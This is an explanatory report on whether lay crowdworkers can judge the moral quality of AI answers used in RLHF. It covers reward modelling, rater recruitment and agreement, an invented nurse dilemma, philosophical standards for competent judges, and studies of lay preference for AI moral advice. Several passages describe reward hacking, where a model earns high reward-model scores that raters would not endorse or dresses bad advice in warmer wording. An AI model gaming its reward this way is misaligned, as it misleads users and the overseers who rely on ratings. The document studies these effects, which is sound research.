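# Whether lay crowdworkers can judge the moral quality of AI responses

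## How paid raters' judgments enter the training of AI systems

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments of their answers. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. After this it may still ramble, invent facts or ignore the question. Developers therefore show paid raters several of the model's answers to the same request, ask which is best, and adjust the model to produce more answers like the ones the raters picked. The work that established the method used lay raters, often called crowdworkers. These are people without training in ethics whom a company pays, through an online platform or a contractor, to judge texts.

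Some of those texts contain moral advice. A user asks whether to report a friend or forgive a parent, the model answers with a verdict and some reasons, and a rater decides which of two such answers to reward. It therefore matters whether lay raters can tell good moral advice from advice that only sounds good. The moral quality of a response is how good it is as moral advice, in both verdict and reasons. Its perceived moral quality is the rating that readers give it. Training directly rewards perceived moral quality, so it improves moral quality only to the extent that the two match.

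### From a choice between two answers to a reward

Two papers document the early practice in detail. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes similar work at Anthropic.

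The process starts with raters comparing answers. In a preference comparison, a rater sees two responses and picks the better one. Anthropic's raters did this at each turn of a chat with a model. OpenAI's raters instead ranked four to nine answers at once, which produces many pairs quickly because a ranking of nine answers contains 36.

The developers then fit a reward model to the comparisons. This is a second language model that reads a request and an answer and puts out a single number, the reward. A formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 connects the rewards with the raters' choices:

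P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of answers A and B. Suppose A has a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1. Then exp(1 − 2) is about 0.37, and the formula gives 1 / 1.37, or about 0.73, so the reward model predicts that a rater would choose A 73 times in 100. Equal rewards give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The prediction depends only on the gap, so adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change it.

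Fitting works in the opposite direction, using raters' choices to adjust the numbers. For each comparison, the reward model's penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the rater's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if she picked B, so an unexpected choice moves the numbers further. If raters keep choosing A 73 times in 100, the gap between the two responses' numbers settles near 1. The procedure never uses the rater's reason for choosing.

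In the last step, the language model writes answers to fresh requests, the reward model scores them in place of the raters, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI also subtracted a penalty when the model drifted too far from its starting point, because a model can learn to get high scores from the reward model in ways that raters would not endorse. Bai and colleagues looked for this effect by splitting their comparisons in half and fitting a reward model to each half. They trained a language model against one reward model and scored its answers with both. The two scores rose together until about 150,000 training samples, after which the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the other.

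Anthropic's researchers checked whether the reward model's predicted probabilities matched the raters' real choices, and for helpfulness the match was very close. A high reward therefore means that people like these raters will probably prefer the answer, so it measures perceived quality. In one test case about American presidential elections, the reward model strongly favoured a fluent but subtly wrong answer over a better one that admitted ignorance. The researchers had written the fluent answer themselves, and it differed from the model-written text the reward model had learned from, so the case is weak evidence about what the raters would have chosen.

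### Recruitment and screening

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. According to Ouyang and colleagues, candidates first took a screening test. Researchers measured how often a candidate agreed with them about which texts were sensitive (toxic, sexual, violent, judgemental or political) and about which answers were better, with a soft cut-off of 75% agreement on each. They also graded the candidate's replies to delicate requests and asked which topics and cultural groups the candidate felt able to judge. This process selected people who were good at spotting sensitive material, but none of the four criteria tested skill in moral reasoning. Of the 19 contractors who answered a later survey, nearly nine in ten had a university degree and about three-quarters were under 35. The largest national groups were Filipino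 and Bangladeshi.

Anthropic recruited mainly on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, inviting US-based workers who held the platform's "Master" qualification. Roughly 20 of them produced about 80% of the early data. The researchers read those workers' conversations and kept the people whose dialogues were varied and sophisticated, because they guessed that people who write well also judge well. They did not select workers by the quality of their choices, except to ban a few whose data was very poor. They also hired a similar number of workers through Upwork and paid them by the hour. Mechanical Turk workers were paid by the task, which encouraged shorter conversations.

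*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) traces this contrast to different ideas of what raters are for. On the "extension" model, raters apply the developers' own judgment on a larger scale, so the right test of a rater is agreement with the developers. On the "evidence" model, raters' choices are evidence about something that does not depend on the developers' opinion, so developers should pick raters who are good at judging it. The Anthropic paper fits this model. On the "authority" model, raters have standing to decide how a system should behave. Raters' moral competence matters most on the evidence model, since on the authority model they can have the right to decide even if they decide badly.

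### Where moral judgment comes in

Most of what OpenAI's raters read had little to do with ethics. Requests to generate text made up 45.6% of the prompts, and open questions another 12.4%. Raters made moral judgments mostly when assessing harm. The instructions for the final evaluations defined a harmless answer as one that causes no physical, psychological or social harm, and listed bad real-world advice among the things to avoid. Raters also ticked boxes for whether an answer "gives harmful advice" or "expresses moral judgment". They would tick the second box whether the judgment was wise or foolish. They ticked both boxes too rarely to show any significant difference between models.

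When OpenAI collected its training data, it told raters to prioritize helpfulness to the user over truthfulness and harmlessness, and it reversed that order only for the final evaluations. For borderline cases in those evaluations, it told raters to ask themselves which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant. That question is sensible for judging service but is a poor test of moral advice, because people sometimes need to hear things they don't want to hear.

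Anthropic mostly let its workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. To collect data on harmlessness, it asked them to provoke the model into bad behaviour and then pick the more harmful of two replies. The first batch contained 42,000 of these comparisons, along with 44,000 for helpfulness. The harmlessness comparisons show which reply is worse, but both may be bad, and Bai and colleagues thought the format was probably not ideal for teaching good behaviour. Personal dilemmas were part of the helpfulness task. Its guidance suggested that a user in a difficult personal situation might need empathy and understanding, and that on sensitive questions the assistant should be humbler and point towards expert help. This guidance is more about how the assistant answers than whether its conclusion is sound.

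To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor label most comparisons, so a single person often decided the label on contested topics. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that some labels rest on value judgments that a contractor's beliefs and cultural background may affect.

### How far the raters agreed

A rater who chose between two answers at random would agree with anyone about half the time, so the useful range for agreement rates is 50% to 100%. OpenAI's earlier work on summaries, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), was the benchmark for the 2022 papers. *Safe RLHF* (2023) compared raters who gave one overall preference with raters who judged helpfulness and safety separately.

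| Source | Who agreed with whom | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Raters with researchers | 73% ± 3 |
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Raters with each other | 73% ± 2 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Screened raters with each other | 72.6% ± 1.5 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Unscreened raters with each other | 77.3% ± 1.3 |
| Bai and colleagues | Raters with researchers | about 63% |
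| *Safe RLHF* | Raters with each other, one overall preference | 61.65% |
| *Safe RLHF* | Raters with each other, helpfulness alone | 69.00% |
| *Safe RLHF* | Raters with each other, safety alone | 66.53% |

The Anthropic researchers and their raters picked the same answer in 63% of cases, a rate the researchers called poor. Part of the reason may be that some conversations are harder to judge. When Anthropic had workers review each other's conversations, those who often raised difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores, because choosing between replies became harder as the conversation grew more sophisticated. A company that dismissed raters for disagreeing might therefore lose the ones who take on hard questions. Researchers also disagree among themselves. When comparing summaries, they agreed about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons, about 80% on the easiest, and about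 95% where they had discussed the comparisons.

None of these figures isolates moral questions. They also measure reliability, meaning how far ratings agree, and raters can agree because they share a bias, such as a preference for confident prose. The finished model seldom reflects disagreement between raters. According to *REALM* (2026), the overwhelming majority of pipelines that fine-tune models on human annotations still treat every annotation as equally reliable.

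### What has changed since 2022

Developers publish little about who does their rating, so it is hard to say how much of this work has since passed to specialists and machines. The most concrete figure comes from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which dismissed close to 500 people, a third of its annotation team, in September 2025, according to The Week's *Elon Musk-led xAI fires around 500 Grok AI trainers* (2025). The people dismissed were generalists, and Gulf News' *Elon Musk’s xAI cuts 500 jobs in Grok shake-up* added that the company planned to increase its specialist team tenfold. This is only one company, and its plan does not show how many specialists it went on to hire, or in what subjects.

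Research papers show the same shift but give no percentages. Many developers now score answers against a rubric, a written list of weighted criteria, and often use a language model, called a model grader, to do the scoring. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) presents evidence that rubrics written by experts work well as training rewards, though its leaderboard is on the website of Surge AI, a company that sells human data. *Rubricon* (2026) reports a training experiment on health questions in which software generates the rubrics and a model grader applies them, with rubrics by human experts used only for the final test. *PLLuM* (2025) describes Polish models whose developers still used outside annotators but reserved every controversial, toxic or adversarial prompt for institute staff with extra training in ethical annotation.

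Preference comparisons remain in use, however. *JudgmentBench* (2026) identifies them and rubrics as the two dominant forms of supervision for tasks where no program can check the answer, and giving moral advice is such a task. Rubrics can also be built from comparisons. The method in *OpenRubrics* (2026) derives its criteria by contrasting preferred answers with rejected ones, so the rubric reflects the preferences of whoever chose between them. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), a rubric writer trained on human preferences predicted held-out human choices 64.6% of the time with one base model, against 61.0% for a version trained on a model's verdicts. This modest gain gives developers a reason to keep collecting human judgments.

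Researchers also use lay judgments to check those of model graders. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) had four model graders and a group of non-experts compare a model before and after training. The majority of model graders favoured the trained version in 63.3% of cases and the majority of people in 50.7%, with many more ties among the people. The paper treats this small comparison only as a diagnostic. Users also supply judgments when a chat product shows them two answers and asks them to choose one, and *Users as Annotators* (2025) studies how to learn from these choices. Public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena rank models by visitors' votes between two anonymous answers.

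OpenAI has gone back to the public for judgments on moral questions in particular. In August 2025 it reported a survey in which more than 1,000 people each ranked four answers to value-laden requests. It compared the rankings with its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, and adopted some changes. In a related project, OpenAI had participants rate criteria for a good answer from −10 to 10 and write their own, which brings lay moral judgment into the rubric.

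### An example: the nurse and the double dose

An invented case makes the difficulty concrete. Lena, a nurse, writes to an AI system that her friend Tom gave a patient a double dose of a blood thinner on the night shift and did not record it. The patient seems well. Tom has two small children and is on his last warning, and he has begged her to say nothing. She asks what she should do. One reply, the polished answer, runs as follows:

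> This is a painful position to be in, and it says a lot about you that you're asking. Loyalty and honesty both matter, and it's wise to honour both. Rules exist to prevent harm, and thankfully no one has been harmed here. Reporting Tom could cost a family its livelihood, while a heartfelt conversation could help him grow. You could tell him kindly that you're concerned and ask him to promise to be more careful. If he sincerely promises, you can let the matter rest, knowing you were kind without abandoning your values.

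The other is the plain answer:

> The doctor in charge needs to know now, because the patient could still bleed and the people deciding on the next dose don't know about the extra one. If you can reach Tom at once, he can report it himself, but this shouldn't wait for him. His job matters, and you can speak up for him later, but it doesn't outweigh the risk to a patient who doesn't know anything went wrong.

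The plain answer has a better verdict and better reasons. The polished answer depends on the claim that no one has been harmed, which nobody can know yet, and it gives no weight to the danger the patient is still in. People might reasonably disagree about whether Lena owes Tom a warning first, but not telling the doctors is much harder to defend.

Suppose 60 of 100 lay raters preferred the polished answer. The Bradley-Terry formula would put its reward about 0.4 above the plain answer's, and training would make answers like it more common. Lena's patient would be no safer, even though the reward model had predicted the raters' preferences correctly.

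## What it takes to be a competent judge of moral quality

Before we can say that the 60 raters who preferred the polished answer made a mistake, we have to say what a competent rater would do. A competent rater tends to rank the morally better response higher because it is better. Competence comes in degrees and varies with the subject. The same person may choose the better response nine times in ten on questions about broken promises but do little better than chance on questions about medical confidentiality.

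The word "because" rules out raters who pick the better answer by luck. A rater who always picks the shorter text would choose the plain answer in Lena's case, but she would also have chosen it if it had told Lena in two short lines to keep quiet. To tell her apart from a competent rater, an experimenter has to change the moral content of the answers while keeping length and tone the same, and then check whether her choices change with it.

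Research on language models draws a similar distinction. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes moral performance as producing acceptable outputs, and moral competence as the capacity to produce them for morally appropriate reasons. It takes the distinction from Haas and colleagues, who warn that a model may imitate the surface of moral reasoning without stable commitments underneath, which they call the "facsimile problem". Lay raters would have to detect such imitations. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), Haas and colleagues started from the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between a speaker's knowledge of a language and her use of it on a particular occasion. A rater, too, may know that a patient's safety comes before a colleague's job and still fail to apply this to the fortieth text of the day. Training uses only the judgments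 she makes, so researchers need to measure how well she judges under working conditions.

### Agreement, liking and persuasion

Agreement between raters is weak evidence of competence. Suppose that every comparison has one morally better answer and that two raters pick the same answer 73% of the time, about the rate OpenAI found. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, but when they agree, they may both be right or both be wrong. Their average accuracy could therefore be anywhere between 13.5% and 86.5%. Reliability only sets an upper limit on how good the raters can be, so assessing their competence also requires evidence of validity, meaning how far ratings measure what they are meant to measure.

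*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on moral reasoning, each with just under 600 people recruited through the survey platform Prolific. Participants compared pairs of written answers to moral scenarios. On average, 72% of raters in one experiment and 73% in the other sided with the majority. The researchers considered this good consistency, and a simulation confirmed that it was better than chance. The result is still modest, because even random choices produce majorities. If eight raters flipped coins, the larger side would hold about 64% of them on average.

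Nobody checked the majority's choices against an outside standard. In the second experiment, the raters found no significant difference between answers by professional philosophers and answers by lay people. The philosophers may have reasoned no better than the lay people, or they may have reasoned better without the raters noticing. The researchers had also picked the best answer from each group for every scenario, which may have narrowed any gap. The agreement rate doesn't show which of these explanations is correct.

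A rater can like an answer without judging it morally better. She might enjoy the warmth of the polished answer, and even wish to receive it herself, while knowing that the plain one gives better advice. If developers ask which answer she prefers, she will name the worse one, but they can fix this by asking which is morally better. Persuasion is harder to fix, because a rater whom the polished answer has convinced that nobody came to harm will call it morally better however the question is worded. Good and bad arguments can both persuade people, so the number of readers an answer persuades doesn't measure its quality.

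### Verdicts and reasons

Suppose Lena receives a third reply: "Tell the doctor in charge now, because the pharmacy counts its stock every week and you'll be in trouble if they find out you knew." This reply gives the same verdict as the plain answer, so a rater who looked only at verdicts would score the two equally. But its reason doesn't mention the patient. If the pharmacy never counted its stock, the same reasoning would give Lena no grounds to speak up. Rewarding this reply does no harm in Lena's case, but a model that learned to reason this way could give bad advice in other cases.

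A rater can also be better at assessing reasons than at reaching verdicts. A rater who weighs loyalty very heavily might notice that the polished answer ignores the danger to the patient and still conclude that Lena should keep quiet. A preference comparison records only the rater's choice, so a developer can't tell which kind of competence, if either, produced it.

Kilov and colleagues use an analogy from mathematics to explain why reasons matter. A system that perfectly predicted how people answer mathematical questions would be bad at mathematics, because it would reproduce their common errors, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller. Research on models has nevertheless concentrated on verdicts. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers that tested the moral competence of language models. All but one looked at verdicts, while 27 assessed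 the quality of the reasoning, nearly always by asking experts or crowdworkers for their opinion. None investigated whether the model reached its verdict for the reasons it gave.

### What could show that raters are wrong

To claim that raters make mistakes, we need an independent standard to check their judgments against, and ethics has no obvious one. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, compare the problem with dermatology. If two dermatologists disagree about whether a mole is cancerous, a biopsy can settle it, but no comparable test exists for a disputed moral case. Researchers often use other people's judgments instead. In the survey by Snoswell and colleagues, 52 papers scored models against a reference standard, and in some of them the standard came from crowdworkers. A researcher who uses crowdworkers' answers as the standard cannot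 discover that crowdworkers as a group are wrong.

One alternative is to use the verdicts of ethicists, who are trained in moral philosophy or applied ethics and work on moral questions professionally. Schuster and Kilov quote the philosopher Peter Singer, who argues that someone who knows moral concepts and arguments and has ample time to think should reach a sound conclusion more often than someone without these advantages. But ethicists disagree about both cases and principles. An early program called MedEthEx learned medical ethics from an ethicist who rated how strongly duties such as avoiding harm bore on each option. It could not learn from two trainers who disagreed, so at best it approximated the opinions of the one who trained it. Choosing the better of two ethicists would require already knowing the right answers. Philosophers also dispute whether moral expertise exists.

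Disagreement between lay raters and a single ethicist therefore doesn't show that the raters are wrong. The evidence against them is stronger when ethicists with opposed theories reach the same verdict. A philosopher who looks only at consequences and one who starts from duties of honesty would probably both tell Lena to alert the doctor. If lay raters disagreed with both, the bias of one school would not easily explain the disagreement.

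Judging cases on which nearly everyone agrees doesn't require an expert. If a rater rewards an answer that recommends torture for fun, a marker can call that a failure without relying on a particular moral theory. Snoswell and colleagues think that moral ground truth is generally out of reach, but they make an exception for such extreme cases. These cases can expose very poor raters, although good performance on them may not carry over to harder questions. Schuster and Kilov explain why with an analogy to face recognition. Software that has learned a face from clear photographs can often recognise it in a blurred one, but it fails even on clear photographs of a face it has never learned. A disputed moral case may resemble the blurred photograph or the unknown face, and nobody can tell which without an independent check.

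A moral view can also be wrong when nearly everyone holds it. Schuster and Kilov imagine a society that glorifies youth, where most people think it right to endanger the old to protect the young. They claim only that one can reasonably think this view is false, and that in that case the consensus is no reason to accept it.

Consensus is more useful for checking how presentation affects ratings. Researchers could describe Lena's options in bare terms to one group of lay people (tell the doctor about the extra dose, or accept Tom's promise and say nothing) and show the two full replies to another. Suppose 95 in 100 of the first group chose to tell the doctor, but 60 in 100 of the second preferred the polished reply that accepted Tom's promise. The ratings would then conflict with what lay people think about the case. That would be evidence of error that doesn't depend on an ethicist's judgment,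 although it wouldn't prove the 95 right, and some raters in the second group might only have been rewarding kindness.

A third approach is to judge the reasoning instead of the conclusion. Kilov and colleagues asked their raters which answer was better at picking out the morally relevant features of a case, weighing them, connecting them with reasons, drawing a conclusion and identifying what further information would matter. By these criteria, the polished answer is weak on relevant features and on missing information. Two people who disagree about how much loyalty matters could still agree on both faults.

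Procedural marks work best for detecting omissions. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026), the rubrics that leading models wrote for analysing moral cases captured 83–89% of the considerations in rubrics written by people, which suggests that a checklist of relevant considerations is feasible. It is harder to check whether an answer weighs those considerations well. An answer could mention the patient, the missing record and Tom's children, and still give the most weight to Tom's job. A judge who calls this a mistake needs a view about what matters more, which is the kind of question the procedural marks were supposed to avoid.

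Somebody also has to decide whether an answer shows the marks of good reasoning. Kilov and colleagues had lay raters decide, so their scores measure how well reasoned the answers seemed. *Crocodile Tears*, by Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu, defines a model's moral expertise partly as the capacity to give credible arguments for a solution. This definition also lets appearance count, because the polished answer is quite credible to a reader who doesn't think about the patient. Snoswell and colleagues prefer to compare each step of the reasoning with the work of human experts, but this again requires knowing who the experts are.

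The last candidate is the rater's own judgment after she has thought again. John Rawls examined what makes such judgments trustworthy in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951). He defined "competent moral judges" as people who have ordinary intelligence, know the facts of the case, look for reasons on both sides, allow for their own biases, and can imagine other people's interests as if these were their own. He left their verdicts and principles out of the definition because he wanted to support moral principles by showing that they fit what competent judges decide. That support would be circular if a judge had to accept those principles to count as competent.

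Nothing on this list requires training in ethics, and many lay raters would probably qualify. The traits are reasons to expect good judgment but don't guarantee it. Rawls trusted only some of these people's judgments, which he called considered judgments. The judge must have nothing to gain from the decision, feel certain of it, and have looked carefully into the facts and heard from everyone concerned. The case must be a real conflict, preferably of a familiar kind, and other competent judges must decide similar cases the same way. A quick, paid choice between two texts about an imaginary nurse fails several of these conditions, so on Rawls's account even a perfectly competent person can produce a rating that deserves little trust.

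Researchers can catch such ratings by asking raters to reflect. They could remind the raters who chose the polished answer that the patient may still bleed, and let them choose again. If most of them switched, their first ratings would be wrong by their own standards. To check that the raters weren't just yielding to pressure, the researchers should also remind those who chose the plain answer about Tom's children and see whether they switch as easily. This method can reveal errors caused by haste or oversight, but not a prejudice that survives reflection.

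### If morality depends on human attitudes

Some philosophers hold that there are no moral facts independent of human attitudes. Whether raters can be wrong on this view depends on which attitudes count. If the right act is the one people would approve after informed reflection, a hurried rater can still get it wrong. A rater's reflective judgment would then help make an answer right, whereas if moral facts were independent of attitudes, it would only be evidence. If the right act is whatever the majority now approves, individuals can err but the majority can't, and a well-run poll would settle Lena's question. If each person's present attitude is right for her, a rater can't be mistaken about her own values, though she can be mistaken about Lena's. On all of these views, a rater who accepts that no harm was done is still relying on a factual claim that nobody has checked.

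Rawls thought that the objectivity of ethics depends on whether there is a reasonable method for accepting and rejecting moral decisions, comparable to the rules by which scientists weigh evidence, and not on whether special moral entities exist. Snoswell and colleagues, who draw on his later work, argue that reasonable people can disagree about most complex moral problems. They suggest asking whether a verdict falls within an acceptable range, has adequate reasons to support it, and is consistent with verdicts on similar cases.

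Tests of raters should account for ties. When two answers are both acceptable and equally well argued, neither is better, and choosing between them takes no competence. Suppose a rater picks the better answer 90% of the time when there is one, but half the pairs in a test are ties for which the researchers picked a winner arbitrarily. Her measured accuracy will be about 70%, which understates her competence.

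### The argument that lay ratings instil moral errors

The case against lay raters has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Training makes a model produce what raters reward.
2. Raters reward what seems good on a quick reading.
3. In ethics, what seems good on a quick reading often isn't good.
4. So training on lay ratings instils moral errors.

The way reward models work supports the claim that training copies what raters reward, at least for helpfulness. Moral advice needs separate evidence, because it makes up a small part of the data, and training on written principles or expert rubrics may outweigh that part. The copying is also imperfect. Schuster and Kilov cite a 2023 survey in which Casper, Davies and colleagues warn that a model can perform poorly in use even if every reward during training was correct. A direct test would train two copies of a model, one on lay choices and one on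 choices that meet an agreed criterion, and compare their advice on new dilemmas.

The claim about quick readings is psychological, and experiments can test it without settling any moral dispute. They would need to vary an answer's wording while keeping its moral content fixed, vary the content while keeping the wording as similar as possible, and vary how long raters have to read. If raters judged by the content and ignored the wording even when rushed, this part of the argument would fail.

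The claim that what seems good often differs from what is good in ethics is the hardest to support, because it requires a criterion for what is good. It also requires more than evidence that raters make mistakes. If 55 of 100 raters choose the better answer and the other 45 choose the worse one for unrelated reasons, the Bradley-Terry formula still puts the better answer's reward about 0.2 higher, so training moves in the right direction. Schuster and Kilov distinguish incidental errors, which a system can overcome by finding patterns across many judgments, from systematic errors, which become part of the pattern it learns.

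The premise therefore has to be that raters' errors lean the same way, for example towards answers that excuse the person asking. This can be true even if most raters choose the better answer. If raters value both sound advice and warm wording, the better answer may win most comparisons, but a model can still raise its reward by wording bad advice more warmly without improving it.

Even if all three premises hold, it doesn't follow that developers should replace lay raters. Ethicists and model graders make errors too, and a developer has to know whose errors are worse. Schuster and Kilov argue more generally that people struggle to evaluate any hard task, such as comparing job applicants without social bias, and that no one can verify people's judgments when the right answer is morally disputed.

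### Competence and the right to a say

A defender of lay raters could accept this argument but reply that ordinary people have standing to shape the values of AI systems, whether or not they are good judges, because these systems affect everyone. Baum (2020), discussing AI designed to follow the aggregate views of society, uses "standing" for the question of whose ethical views to include, which he separates from the questions of how to identify and combine those views.

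Standing, or the right to decide, is separate from competence, and neither implies the other. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, the political philosopher David Estlund (2009) calls inferring authority from knowledge the "expert/boss fallacy" and objects, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor knows more than her patient about the illness, but her right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Similarly, proof that ethicists judge better would not entitle them to set the values of a system that millions of people use. Having the right to decide also doesn't make someone good at deciding. A jailer has a duty to hold a defendant whom a jury convicted after a proper trial, even if the jury was wrong.

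Estlund thinks that authority requires some competence. If fairness were all that mattered, he argues, a society could replace elections with coin flips, which are just as fair and much cheaper. People wouldn't accept this, or a court that reached its verdicts at random, because they expect elections and courts to do at least somewhat better than chance. An appeal to standing therefore needs some evidence that lay people judge moral questions better than chance, but not that they match experts.

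Defenders also have to show that the raters represent the public, and OpenAI's screened contractors were not a sample of it. Schuster and Kilov argue that RLHF would lack democratic legitimacy even if everyone affected took part. Unlike voters in a referendum, who can debate a proposal and know what they are voting for, raters judge one set of answers at a time without debate and can't foresee what policy the model will learn from their choices. Public-input exercises, in which people vote on written principles, address part of this objection, but Schuster and Kilov point out that the voters still can't predict how a model will apply the principles.

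The appeal to standing is also stronger for some questions than for others. The public may have a right to decide whether an AI system should give Lena a verdict or only set out her options, but whether the patient is still at risk doesn't depend on what the public decides.

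## Studies in which lay raters preferred AI moral advice to human advice

Between 2023 and 2025, three research teams asked lay people to compare answers to moral or social questions from a language model and from human writers. In all three studies, raters preferred the model's answers on most of the qualities they judged, and two of the studies included answers by a professional ethicist. The ratings measure perceived moral quality, and none of the teams set out to test whether the raters were competent judges.

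### The comparative Moral Turing Test

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed that a machine passes a test of intelligence if a judge who questions both it and a person can't tell which is which. In 2000 Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser considered a version limited to moral questions, but saw that a machine that gave consistently better answers than people would fail because it would be easy to recognise. So they proposed the comparative Moral Turing Test, in which the judge doesn't know which party is the machine and says whether one is less moral than the other. The machine passes if judges rate it no worse than the person.

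Allen and colleagues imagined judges reading descriptions of what a person and a machine had done. The later studies used written answers instead, so a model could pass by writing well about morality. The test also assumes that the judges are competent. A tie counts as a pass, so almost any machine would pass if the judges chose at random.

### Comparisons with ordinary people

In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) ran what they believed was the first systematic version of such a test. They wrote ten cases of someone breaking a rule, five of them moral offences (such as robbing a man at gunpoint) and five breaches of convention (such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral). 68 undergraduates in an introductory philosophy course explained in a few sentences why each act was or was not wrong. Two trained raters then picked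 the best student answer for each case, partly by how much they agreed with it.

GPT-4 answered the same question, and the researchers kept its first answer each time. They limited it to 600 characters because its answers had been much longer than the students'. They also corrected grammar in both sets of answers and removed phrases such as "in my opinion". GPT-4's answers still averaged 405 characters, compared with 324 for the students'.

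The raters came from Prolific, received $3 each and matched the US adult population in age, gender and ethnicity. Of the 363 people who agreed to take part, 64 did not finish and 13 failed attention or comprehension questions, which left 286. The abstract gives the sample as 299, which includes the 13 who failed those questions.

Participants saw the two passages side by side and answered ten questions, such as which author was more virtuous. They could choose either passage or say they had no preference. The researchers had not yet mentioned computers. When they asked who might have written the passages, only seven participants guessed a non-human source.

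For each question, a participant's score was the number of pairs in which she favoured GPT-4 minus the number in which she favoured the student. Scores could range from −10 (always the student) to 10 (always GPT-4).

| Quality | Average margin for GPT-4, out of 10 | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| More intelligent | 2.96 | Yes |
| More rational | 2.40 | Yes |
| Participant agrees with it more | 2.10 | Yes |
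| More trustworthy | 1.54 | Yes |
| More virtuous | 1.17 | Yes |
| More fair | 1.12 | Yes |
| Author is a better person | 1.08 | Yes |
| More compassionate | −0.01 | No |

Questions about bias and emotion also produced no significant difference after the researchers corrected for running ten tests. A margin of about 2 means that a participant who always chose one of the two picked GPT-4 six times and the student four times. Aharoni and colleagues report a large overall effect (r = 0.64), but this statistic mostly reflects how consistently participants leaned towards GPT-4. The lean was modest, with a median overall score of 1.4 out of 10, and was stronger for moral offences than for breaches of convention.

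The paper includes both answers about the armed robbery. The student wrote that the robber had hurt an innocent, hard-working man to feed his addiction. GPT-4 wrote that the robber had used force and intimidation, which violated the victim's right to safety and personal autonomy. Both the student and GPT-4 called the act wrong, so a rater who preferred one answer must have been responding to the reasons or the wording. GPT-4's explanation of why the act was wrong is more precise and sounds more professional. Neither answer is advice, since nobody in these cases was asking what to do.

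The researchers then revealed that a computer had written one passage in each pair and asked participants to identify it. They had predicted that participants would do no better than chance, but the typical participant got seven out of ten right. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that participants may have recognized GPT-4's passages because they seemed higher in quality. When participants explained how the passages differed, about 70% mentioned word choice and the same share mentioned length.

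*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) began with a similar comparison between GPT-3.5-turbo and a representative sample of Americans. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 501 US adults rated explanations of moral judgments from both sources. The raters found the model's explanations more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful, and agreed with its judgments more often, though the differences were small.

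Kilov and colleagues found a similar pattern, but also a limit to it. Their first experiment compared six models with lay writers on moral scenarios from published datasets. The questions to raters called both the models and the lay writers "participants". No model scored significantly worse than the lay writers on any of the five aspects of moral reasoning. GPT-4o did best, scoring significantly higher than the lay writers on four. Its largest lead, for identifying morally relevant features, was 0.33 on the Bradley-Terry scale, meaning a rater would choose its answer over the human one about 58% of the time.

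The published scenarios might have given the models an advantage, because the scenarios could have been in their training data and already pointed out what mattered morally. For the second experiment, the researchers wrote new scenarios and hid the morally relevant facts among irrelevant details. This time, raters judged several models significantly worse than people at picking out those facts.

### Comparisons with professional advisers

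Advice columnists are a harder comparison for a model because giving advice is their job. Howe, Fay and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT’s advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists*, randomly selected five questions from each of ten well-known columns, including *Dear Abby*, *Miss Manners* and *The Ethicist*. In June 2023 they gave the questions to ChatGPT, running GPT-4, and kept its first answer to each. They removed any phrase that revealed the author from both ChatGPT's and the columnists' answers.

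In one study, researchers recruited 404 workers on Mechanical Turk, though two records were unusable. Each worker read one question with an answer from ChatGPT and an answer from a human, then chose which was more balanced, complete, empathetic and helpful, and which was better. A clear majority chose ChatGPT's answer on all five criteria.

ChatGPT's answers were also about twice as long as the columnist's, averaging 281 words against 142. Howe and colleagues therefore ran a second survey with 401 new workers, one of whom they excluded, and told ChatGPT to use fewer words than the columnist had. Its answers now averaged 143 words, and workers still preferred them on every measure, so length alone can't explain the preference. The paper shows the shares only in a chart, but the test statistics imply that about 73% of workers in the second survey thought ChatGPT's answer was better, and about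 69% thought it was more empathetic.

The survey did not include a question about which answer was morally better. The columns cover manners and office life as well as ethics, so a worker might call an answer better because it was more practical or more soothing. Columnists also have to entertain readers other than the person who wrote in, which ChatGPT was not asked to do.

Workers could not reliably identify the computer's answer: 54% guessed correctly in the first survey and 49% in the second. Most still wanted a human to answer their own questions about social dilemmas (77% and 85%). Participants in the study by Aharoni and colleagues were also reluctant to ask a chatbot for moral advice. People can therefore rate a model's text highly without wanting a model to advise them.

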